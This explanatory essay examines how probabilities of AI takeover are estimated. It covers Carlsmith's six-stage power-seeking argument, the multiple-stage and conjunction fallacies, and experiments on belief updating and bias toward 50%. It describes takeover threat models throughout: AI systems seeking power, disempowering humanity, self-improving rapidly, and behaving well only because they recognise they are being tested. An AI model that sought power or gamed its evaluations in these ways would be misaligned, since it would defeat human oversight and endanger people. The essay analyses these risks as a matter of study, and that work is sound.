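# The multiple-stage fallacy and the conjunction fallacy in estimates of AI takeover

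## How a takeover scenario is turned into a probability

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity against its will. None has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. People instead use two main methods. They can judge the probability of the outcome directly, which gives a whole estimate, or they can split the scenario into stages, put a probability on each and multiply, which gives a staged estimate. Some critics argue that staged estimates make takeover look much less likely than it is. Research on human judgement raises the opposite concern, that a scenario described in enough detail seems more likely than it is.

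Public estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. They reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a widely read post; Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and added that anybody who offers such a figure is making a wild guess. The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different outcomes. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A takeover need involve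 only the loss of control.

### Probability without a track record

A probability for a one-off event is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident someone is that the event will happen. Someone who gives takeover a 5% probability is as confident of it as of drawing the only black ball from an urn of twenty. Frequentist statisticians reserve the word "probability" for events that repeat. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 essay that estimates the probability of AI catastrophe, takes the Bayesian view that single events, including human extinction, can have probabilities. A drawback of this view is that no single takeover forecast can be checked against a frequency. One can instead check a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether, over many questions, the events to which she gives 20% happen about a fifth of the time.

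Subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. Suppose Anna is taking two trains and gives each, considered by itself, an 80% chance of running on time. The probability that both run on time can't be higher than 80%, because a conjunction is never more likely than any of its parts. A disjunction, such as at least one train running on time, is never less likely than any of its parts.

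To calculate the probability of the conjunction, Anna needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The probability of B given A is written P(B|A). Trains in the same region tend to run late on the same snowy mornings. Snow is a shared cause, a fact about the world that makes several events more likely or less likely together. If the first train is on time, it is probably not snowing, so Anna should raise her estimate for the second train from 80% to, say, 95%. The chance that both trains run on time is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. If she had multiplied the two stand-alone figures, she would have got 64%. For the disjunction, she adds the two stand-alone figures and subtracts the overlap so as not to count it twice, which gives 80% + 80% − 76% = 84%.

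The rule she used for the conjunction comes straight from the definition of conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). To add a third event C, say a free taxi at the last station, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same step again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of stages. If Anna gives the taxi a 90% chance once both trains have come in on time, her chance of the whole sequence is about 68%. The rule works even if the events depend on each other, as long as she judges each one as if everything before it had already happened.

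### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) applied this rule to takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects part of the argument but treats it as a leading formulation of the case for concern. The short labels in the table are Thorstad's.

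| Stage | In plain words | Probability, given the stages before it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
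| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
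| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to about 5%. Takeover is already complete at the fifth stage, and the sixth is more a value judgement than a further event. So on his numbers, the probability of takeover itself, by this route and by 2070, is slightly higher than that total.

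His reasons show what it means to condition on earlier stages. He gives the fourth premise 65% because assuming the second and third means assuming that people are building flawed systems and are strongly tempted to use them. The remaining 35% comes largely from "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people in time, and from companies' strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of everything. But he adds that a world which has let things get that far is already in serious trouble, which is evidence about the fifth stage that an estimator would notice only by assuming the first four had happened.

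The third premise, also at 40%, is uncertain for a different reason. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But a system in use meets only some circumstances, and its makers can restrict what it is able to do. He is unsure how much harder a safe system would be to build in practice than an unsafe one. Thorstad restates all six premises as unconditional claims, which is reasonable for a philosopher asking whether each is true, but Carlsmith's percentages apply only to the conditional versions.

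Carlsmith does not present the total as a measurement. When he put low and high values into the stages, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he reported that his overall figure had risen above 10%, without printing new numbers for the stages. Small increases would have been enough. Raising the first five stages to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and leaving the sixth unchanged, gives a product just over 10%. None of these changes exceeds twelve percentage points, and most readers would have trouble justifying 40% over 46%.

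People still estimate the chance of doom by multiplying probabilities. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* assigns probabilities to eleven claims, any one of which would defeat the case for doom. Multiplying through gives a 42.22% chance of doom, which the essay then cuts to 17.42% by giving heavy weight to superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. A year earlier, the same author had calculated a product of 37.5% and adjusted it to 3.38%. The product rose by less than five percentage points between the two estimates, but the published figure grew fivefold, mostly because the author changed how he adjusted the product.

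### What a sudden takeover would add

Carlsmith's argument does not require the sudden takeover many people picture, in which a system improves itself over a few days and nobody can stop it. He separates several ideas that are often grouped together, including a very rapid rise in AI capability, a rise that leaves one actor far ahead of everyone else, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself, and he assumes none of them. On his account, power could pass gradually to many competing AI systems, as long as humans end up without it. He points out that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world.

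A fast version therefore has extra stages. The first is the rapid gain itself. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reconstructs the argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the speed of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort and R is the resistance. If a smarter system puts proportionally more effort into improving itself, and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall objects that R may rise too, because the easy improvements run out first. If R rises in step with I, growth settles towards a constant rate and there is no explosion. The rapid gain therefore needs its own probability, because AI systems could help to build better AI systems without producing it.

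The next stage requires a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. A system that improves quickly will not gain this lead if its rivals improve just as quickly.

The system must then turn its lead into control before anyone can respond. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examines this part most closely. In his chain, a superintelligent agent must exist, it must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, it must quickly turn that knowledge into control over things that matter, and the resulting power must go to harmful use at once. "Quickly" here means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. The second step is a disjunction inside the conjunction, because either way of having the knowledge is enough. Luuk thinks the agent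 cannot acquire missing knowledge quickly if it has to come from physical experiments, since intelligence does not make a slow experiment run faster, but he allows that purely digital routes could be much quicker. He assigns no probabilities.

A fast takeover is one kind of takeover, so it cannot be likelier than takeover in general. To estimate its probability, one must reassess Carlsmith's later stages on the assumption of a rapid gain in capability, not just multiply his product by further fractions for speed and a decisive lead. Carlsmith notes that such a gain would leave the world less time to learn from early failures and correct them, which makes disempowerment likelier if the gain happens. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* in September 2026, considers the risk from present models low. He worries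 about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, a stage that Carlsmith's scenario does not require.

### Two opposite charges

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the first charge the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages required for an outcome, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky argues that this method makes almost any outcome look improbable, because people update too little on the earlier stages having happened, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid high probabilities. If he is right about how people make these estimates, a figure like Carlsmith's 5% is too low, and a sceptic could lower it further by listing more stages.

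The second charge starts from the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous with their description of a woman called Linda. Each detail added to a takeover story, such as how the system escapes, copies itself or hides, makes the story easier to picture but is also one more thing that has to be true. Anyone who then judges the outcome as a whole may be responding to the vividness of the story. On this view, dividing the scenario into stages is a remedy because it forces the forecaster to consider each requirement separately. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go a certain way, and he admits that his own scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go".

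Both charges came up in an exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the risk at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the review made all three of the errors Yudkowsky had described. The blogger had anticipated this objection. He wrote that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and that "errors are possible in both directions" because people also go wrong by failing to multiply at all.

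The chain rule is a theorem, so if the stage probabilities are right, their product is the right probability for the conjunction of those stages. People can still dispute the inputs, or whether the conjunction is the event they want to estimate. Rob Bensinger raised the second issue in a 2021 comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that all six premises hold, but Bensinger noticed that Carlsmith treats it as roughly the probability of any catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The two events differ because people might, for instance, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, and the second premise would then be false while the catastrophe still happened. Carlsmith agrees that his product is a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Bensinger thought that even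 the adjusted figure reflected far too much confidence that there would be no catastrophe.

The same distinction applies to anyone who makes both kinds of estimate. Someone who puts the overall probability of takeover at 20%, but gets 5% by multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages, is consistent only if she thinks other routes to takeover account for the remaining 15 percentage points. If she doesn't think so, she has to change one of her estimates, and the chain rule doesn't determine which.

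## Failing to update after each stage

The criticism that multiplying the probabilities of stages makes an outcome look too improbable grew out of an election forecast. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote about "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", the hurdles he thought Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's argument, lists them as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

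By late March 2016 Trump had cleared the first four stages. Silver's August numbers implied a 25% chance that he would clear the last two, but prices in prediction markets, where traders bet on events, implied a chance near 75% that he would win the nomination. Yudkowsky calculated that this meant something like 90% and 80% for the two remaining stages, and remarked on how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market price to support them. Trump won the nomination.

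### Silver's post-mortem

Silver published his own account of the failure in May 2016. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* lists its five main points, none of which concerns multiplying stages. He mostly blamed the lack of a statistical model. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, quotes his admission that the early figures were "subjective odds" and reports his explanation that he had no model because the present nomination process, which dates only from 1972, offers too little data to build one. Silver added that a single event is a poor test of calibration, though he still thought his early forecasts had been overconfident. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, quotes his verdict that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate".

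As a rough check, combining Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages with the market's 75% for the last two together gives 1/16 × 0.75, or 4.7%. That is more than twice his original 2% but still below his later standard of 10% to 15%, so by that standard he must have set the early stages too low as well. Reaching that range would require an average of about 70% across the six stages.

The market's 75% is also a generous benchmark, because traders in March knew more than that Trump had cleared four stages. They had seen his margins and delegate count, and he may have been in a stronger position than most candidates who get that far. Morris reports that in early January, before anyone had voted, Silver gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance. Four remaining stages at 50% each would have given 6%, so watching Trump survive for five months had already led Silver to raise his estimates for the later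 stages.

Not everyone accepts the revised figure either. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, agreed that the lack of a real model was a problem. But in Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, he complained that a revised starting probability of 10% to 12% was high enough to spare Silver embarrassment and low enough to keep him credible. One of Wang's readers explained where the figure came from. Silver had found six or eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, none of whom won. If every possible success rate is treated as equally likely at the start, the estimate is 1/8 after no wins in six attempts and 1/10 after no wins in eight. This method estimates the overall probability from past cases, without dividing it into stages. The Trump forecast vividly illustrates the multiple-stage fallacy but is weak evidence that the error is common,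 since it is one event and nobody knows what the right forecast would have been.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky originally called the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people commit it while warning others against the conjunction fallacy. The errors he has in mind are updating too little after each stage, overlooking other routes to the outcome and being reluctant to assign high probabilities. He did not think overlooked routes were critical to Silver's forecast, although Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight and so did not need to pass the sixth stage.

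Yudkowsky puts the failure to update "first and foremost". Even someone who knows the chain rule, as Silver surely did, can easily make this mistake. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver pictured the Trump he knew in August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten most of the field, and asked what American politics would have to be like for that to have happened. Even a forecaster who tries to do this may update too little. Yudkowsky suspects that people update much less on a surprise they imagine than on the same surprise when they see it.

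A small example shows how much is at stake. Suppose an outcome requires five stages, and the estimator does not know which of two worlds she lives in. With probability 0.3 it is a permissive world, where each stage has a 0.9 chance. Otherwise it is a resistant world, where each stage has a 0.3 chance. Within either world the stages are independent of each other. The probability of any one stage, considered by itself, is

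0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

which is close to a coin toss. If she multiplies five of these together, she gets 2.5%. But the world does not change between one stage and the next, so she should work out the probability of all five stages in each world and then combine the two:

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.3⁵ = 0.177 + 0.002 = 0.179

The right answer is 17.9%, seven times the naive one. The chain rule gives the same result if she updates after each stage. Each stage is three times as likely to happen in the permissive world as in the resistant one, so each stage that happens triples her odds of being in the permissive world.

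| Stage | Chance that the world is permissive, given the stages before | Chance of this stage, given the stages before | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 56% | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 79% | 78% | 24% |
| 4 | 92% | 85% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 17.9% |

By the time she reaches the fifth stage, she should have raised her probability for it from 50% to 88%. The increase comes entirely from what she has learned about the sort of world she is in, not from evidence about that stage in particular.

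The size of the correction depends on how much the possible worlds differ, which the stand-alone probabilities don't show. If each stage had a probability of 0.55 in one world and 0.45 in the other, instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its stand-alone probability would still be 0.48, but the correct total would be only 2.8%, barely above the naive product.

### Imagined surprises and real ones

Yudkowsky offered no data for his claim that people update too little on imagined events, but economists have since tested a similar claim. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) report an online experiment with 450 people. A computer picked one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and stated the probability that the ball came from each bag. A third saw the ball's colour before answering. Another third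 answered for a hypothetical colour, for instance by supposing that the ball was blue, which requires the same calculation.

Those who saw the ball missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average. Among those who only imagined its colour, the average error was four points larger. They also erred more strongly in the direction Yudkowsky predicts. Aina and colleagues measured this with a number α in the equation

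posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^α

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the colour is from one bag than from the other. A perfect reasoner has α = 1, and a lower value means that she draws too weak a conclusion from the evidence. It was 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for people who imagined it.

In the five-stage example, a stage that happens should triple the odds of the permissive world. An estimator with α = 0.63 only doubles them, and her total comes out at 11.8% instead of 17.9%. With α = 0.76 it would be 14.1%. An estimator who errs as much as people do in the laboratory would therefore give a figure about a third too low, a much smaller error than the sevenfold one from not updating at all. More than half of the shortfall comes from updating too little in a way that she would also show with real events. The calculation is rough because the participants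 dealt with one ball at a time and knew the contents of both bags, while someone estimating takeover has to imagine several surprises in a row and guess what each one would reveal.

In a third version of the experiment, participants gave answers for both colours side by side. This removed the loss of accuracy from imagining the ball's colour when the two colours were equally informative, but did not help when they were not. The two outcomes of a stage are usually not equally informative. In the five-stage example, a stage that happens multiplies the odds of the permissive world by three, whereas one that fails divides them by seven. Of 38 academic economists whom Aina and colleagues asked beforehand, only one correctly predicted that people who considered both possibilities in advance would be less accurate than people who saw the ball.

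An earlier experiment found that some people miss the inference altogether. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, had each participant vote alongside two computers on the colour of a hidden ball, with a prize if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. Both always voted red if it was red, and each voted blue with a probability known to the participant if it was blue. The participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue, so she should always vote blue. When participants saw the computers disagree before voting, only 22% failed to work this out. When those who had succeeded then voted without seeing the computers' votes, and so had to imagine the disagreement, 79% failed.

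People may also misjudge how easily they change their minds. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies in which people expected to look at more evidence before reaching a conclusion than they actually did. A forecaster who made the same mistake would expect to stay cautious after two or three surprising stages, when in fact she would have changed her view by then. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion only indirectly, because people can reach a judgement quickly and still be wrong.

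### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized another estimate, by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman listed the things that could go wrong, gave each a probability and found success unlikely. Yudkowsky called this estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

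Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2016), answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had used conditional probabilities all along and had explained this in a footnote. For instance, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go bankrupt given that society had not collapsed. He had left out other routes to revival because he could not find a strong one. He put the chance that doctors would repair a frozen body directly, instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He also denied that he was a sceptic looking for a low number, saying that he had decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up and had hoped to reach it.

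Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and absorb what they would mean, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He had tried to allow for this difficulty. For example, he thought simulating him was unlikely to prove too expensive, because a civilisation able to scan a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example of what he could still have missed. By the commenter's reading, Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would all go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case most of the later risks would be smaller too, including the risk that nobody ever develops the technology for revival. The commenter noted that checking for explanations like this across some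 thirty separate probabilities is a daunting task.

Kaufman's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky had condemned a method on the basis of two examples. Kaufman gave a counterexample: businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but not of estimating conditional probabilities by imagination. A business can measure what share of people who have filled a basket go on to pay, so its figures are already conditional. A takeover estimate has no such data, so the estimator has to picture an unlikely world and ask what else would be true in it.

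Other commenters objected to the word "fallacy". One pointed out that it could refer either to the specific mistakes Yudkowsky describes or to any analysis in stages, and that a critic who blurs the two can dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. The objection is fair, because the chain rule is valid and an estimate can use several stages without making any of the three errors. Yudkowsky invites the confusion by advising against the whole style of reasoning. His argument doesn't justify that advice, because it shows that the stage probabilities are likely to be too low, and a forecaster can respond by raising them.

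### Shared causes in takeover scenarios

Carlsmith describes several conditions that would make more than one of his stages more likely. The clearest is competition. A developer with a secure lead might spend extra months on safety, but one with a rival close behind may accept more risk to stay ahead, which pushes the rival to do the same. That pressure strengthens the incentive to build powerful AI agents, makes people more willing to deploy unsafe ones, and would plausibly make them slower to shut a system down once it starts doing damage. So if the early stages happen because competition is fierce, the later ones are more likely too.

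The number of developers could have a similar effect. Carlsmith expects that once a few organisations can build such systems, many more will follow unless somebody prevents it, and a larger number makes it more likely that at least one is careless. Poor understanding of AI systems is another shared cause. Developers who cannot tell how a system reaches its decisions will struggle to make it safe and are also more likely to miss safety problems in testing, particularly if the system behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

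Carlsmith is unsure how strong these pressures will be. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first without a general collapse in safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability stop them from cutting too many corners. Someone who does not know whether AI will resemble the drug industry is in the same position as the estimator with her two worlds. If they then assume that companies have deployed power-seeking systems that caused a trillion dollars of damage, they should become much more confident that the safeguards are weak, and estimate the remaining stages on that basis.

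The 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog shows how hard it is for readers to tell whether an estimator has updated after each stage. He gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will produce AI systems that are safe enough and, if it does not, a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods will. But if ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that the whole problem is hard. If that evidence led him to put the second chance at 50%, his total would rise to 4.3%. He says that he conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, so he may already have lowered the second figure from, say, 90% to 70% for this reason. Readers cannot know, because he gives only the conditional figure. They could see the size of the update if estimators also gave the stand-alone figure.

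Harms thinks that good intentions are not enough, and objects to the blogger's use of the "outside view" on each step, meaning a judgement from general experience rather than from the details of the case. He gives an example in which splitting an outcome into stages raises the estimated risk from AI. Suppose someone splits humanity's survival of superintelligent AI over a century into a hundred years and gives each a reasonable-sounding 99%. That implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. Yet people who had lived alongside superintelligence for 67 years would surely have more than a 99% chance of surviving the next year. Updating too little lowers the estimate for whichever outcome the forecaster has split into stages, which in this example is survival.

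### Stages as evidence for a rival's view

People usually estimate the probability of takeover because they disagree with somebody about it, and this gives them a further reason to update. If three stages that a sceptic thought unlikely have all happened, she has also learned that the people who expected them predict this subject better than she does. She should give more weight to their view of the fourth stage, even if she cannot see what is wrong with her own reasoning. This is hard to do when she is only imagining that the stages have happened, because she has to defer to a way of thinking she does not share.

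The calculation in the two-worlds example also applies here if the permissive world is the one in which the pessimist's picture of AI is correct, and 0.3 is the sceptic's initial trust in the pessimist. The argument works only if forecasters hold general outlooks that affect many stages at once. There is some sign of this among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, whose answers on different stages tended to be high or low together.

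A result in mathematical logic seems to support a much stronger conclusion. *Logical Induction* (2016) is about how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The probabilities are prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A "logical inductor" is a set of prices from which no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

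By one of the paper's theorems, if a reasonably fast program produces an endless list of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on the nth day approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof would take far longer to find. If the price kept falling short, a trader could keep buying the cheap shares and profit without limit. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. A second theorem extends the result to a reasoner that assumes extra statements. Together the theorems imply that if an ideal reasoner assumes the first n claims from a simple source are true, its confidence in the next claim approaches certainty as n grows, however doubtful it found each claim beforehand. The pessimist would then be in Ramanujan's position, and a sceptic who imagines the early stages happening should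 end up trusting the pessimist.

This does not carry over to a takeover estimate with five or six stages. The theorem describes what happens as the list grows without end, and *Logical Induction* places no limit on how long the reasoner may take to learn the pattern. It therefore doesn't determine how much to trust a source after four correct claims. It also gives no way to choose between two sources that have agreed so far. For example, a pessimist who expects all five stages to happen and a moderate who expects only the first four have the same record after four stages, but they disagree about the fifth.

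With so few stages, the sceptic has to rely on ordinary updating, and how far she should update depends on how far apart the forecasts were. If the pessimist gave each of four stages 90% and the sceptic gave each 30%, the odds in the pessimist's favour rise 81-fold once all four have occurred. If they gave 60% and 50%, the odds only double, and a sceptic who began with 30% trust in the pessimist would end with 47%. Her estimate for a fifth stage would go from 53% to about 55%. The argument from rival views is sound, but it requires a large correction only if her rivals gave those early stages much higher probabilities than she did.

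### When an early failure makes the next stage less likely

When a stage happens, it can also change the world in ways that make the next one less likely. Carlsmith points out that if planes crashed all the time, people would stop flying. He cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. An AI system that tried to seize power and failed might provoke a much stronger reaction. Bentham's Bulldog treats this reaction as a separate stage. He expects near misses before any AI system is capable of takeover, and gives a 60% chance that people would respond by shutting the dangerous systems down.

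The five-stage example can include such a response. Suppose governments react to the fourth stage strongly enough to halve the chance of the fifth in both worlds. The probability of the fifth stage, given the first four, then drops from 88% to 44%. An estimator who forgot to update would still use 48%, the stage's probability when considered by itself, which is now slightly too high. The total falls to 8.9%, still more than three times the naive 2.5%, because the second, third and fourth stages keep their higher probabilities. The response would have to cut the last stage to about 13% to bring the total down to 2.5%.

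The order of events also matters, because a response that comes before a stage is one reason the stage might not happen. Carlsmith counts early warnings among his reasons for doubting that power-seeking systems will ever do a trillion dollars of damage. If they do it anyway, either the warnings never came or people did not act on them effectively. The damage could still provoke a stronger reaction, but the estimator should expect less from that reaction than she would have before she knew that early warnings had not prevented the damage.

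## Cautious stage probabilities and the number of stages

An estimator who updates correctly after every stage can still end up with a total that is too low. In the five-stage example, correct updating raised the last stage to 88%, and many people hesitate to give a probability that high, which is the third error on Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky thinks people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a sceptic can make any outcome look unlikely by adding stages, even if readers supply the probabilities themselves. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly argues that splitting the risk into premises, as Carlsmith's report does, biases estimates downward, partly because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities.

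### How the loss grows with each stage

Suppose an event has probability p, and someone splits it into n stages, each with the same probability given that the earlier ones occurred. The stage probabilities must multiply to p, so each must be the nth root of p, or p^(1/n). If the event has a 50% chance, each stage needs a probability of about 79% with three stages and 94% with twelve. An estimator who splits the same event into more stages therefore has to be much more confident in each one.

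Now suppose she knows the right probabilities but states every one of them a fifth of the way closer to 50%:

stated probability = 0.8 × true probability + 0.1

If the true total is 50%, her product depends heavily on how many stages she uses.

| Number of stages | True probability of each | Stated probability of each | Product of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
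| 3 | 79% | 73% | 40% |
| 6 | 89% | 81% | 29% |
| 12 | 94% | 86% | 15% |

With this habit, she never gives anything a probability above 90%. Her final estimate therefore can't exceed about 28% with twelve stages or 8% with twenty-four, even if the outcome is certain. The habit lowers the estimate for whichever outcome someone has split into stages, so it would also mislead a pessimist who lists everything people must get right to survive. A dialogue on the forum LessWrong makes such a list, with about two dozen problems.

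The effect reverses when the stages are unlikely. If six stages each have a true probability of 30%, their product is 0.07%. The same pull raises each stage to 34% and roughly doubles the product, to 0.15%. The pull multiplies a stage with true probability s by 0.8 + 0.1/s, which is below 1 only if s is above one half. The pull on a single unlikely stage can offset the pull on several likely ones. Six stages at 90% and one at 10% have a true product of 5.3%, and pulling them all towards the middle gives 5.5%.

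This matters for the published takeover estimates because several of their stages are below 50%. Carlsmith put two of his five stages up to disempowerment at 40%. If he had shifted each of the five a fifth of the way from his actual estimate to 50%, undoing the shift would raise three and lower two, and the product would rise from 5.4% to 5.8%. The same correction would lower Bentham's Bulldog's total. He put the failure of ordinary training at 30%, the failure of more sophisticated methods at 30% and the failure of people to shut dangerous systems down at 40%. Undoing the shift lowers these to 25%, 25% and 37.5%. Those three alone multiply to 2.3%, which is already below his total of 2.6% for all five stages.

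So a general drift towards the middle cannot explain why his total is low, although Harms accused him of this error along with the other two. Harms may believe that one of those stages should be 90% rather than 30%, but a habit of caution would only lower 90% to about 80%, so a gap that large is a disagreement about AI. Caution would also have left Silver's 50% stages unchanged.

### Random error and the middle of the scale

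Random error can pull a forecaster's probabilities towards the middle even if she isn't being cautious. If the right answer is 95%, she can err much further downward than upward, so random mistakes tend to lower her average estimate. In 1994 the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu proposed an explanation of this kind for patterns that others had attributed to biased reasoning.

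Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, give a particularly simple version. In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. With probability d, she misreads an episode, counting the event when it did not happen or missing it when it did. If the event happened in a share P of the episodes, she correctly counts P × (1 − d) of them and wrongly counts (1 − P) × d, so her average estimate is

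P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

With d = 0.1, this is 0.8P + 0.1, which moves P a fifth of the way toward 50%, as in the table above. One misreading in ten therefore reduces a 50% chance to 15% over twelve stages.

Costello and Watts tested the model with combinations of answers whose errors should cancel. They asked 83 people how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland, including pairs such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. In the model, each of the four answers contains one extra d, and two of these are added and two subtracted, so the average should still be zero. It was 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 100, although many of the individual answers were inconsistent with each other. In a second experiment, with 66 people, they also used combinations that should leave one or two d's uncancelled,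 and those with two averaged about twice those with one.

These results fit random error well, but other explanations are possible. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a rival account from 2020, notes that the first combination deviates predictably from zero for particular pairs of events. It proposes that people imagine a few cases and then hedge because the sample is small. Both random error and this hedging pull answers towards the middle.

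Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured the pull more directly, because they knew the true probabilities. They showed 29 students marbles drawn from five boxes, in samples that exactly matched each box's contents, and then asked for the chance that the next marble would be solid or striped. On average, the students put the chance of a solid marble at about 83% when the truth was 95%, 71% when it was 80%, and 32% when it was 20%. These answers lie between a quarter and two fifths of the way from the true probability to 50%, so a pull of one fifth is not an extreme assumption. The errors were proportionally larger for the unlikely outcome. In the two boxes where only 5% of the marbles were striped, the students put the chance of a striped one at 24% and 27%. An estimator who judged a near-certain stage of a takeover this way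 would overstate its chance of failing about fivefold.

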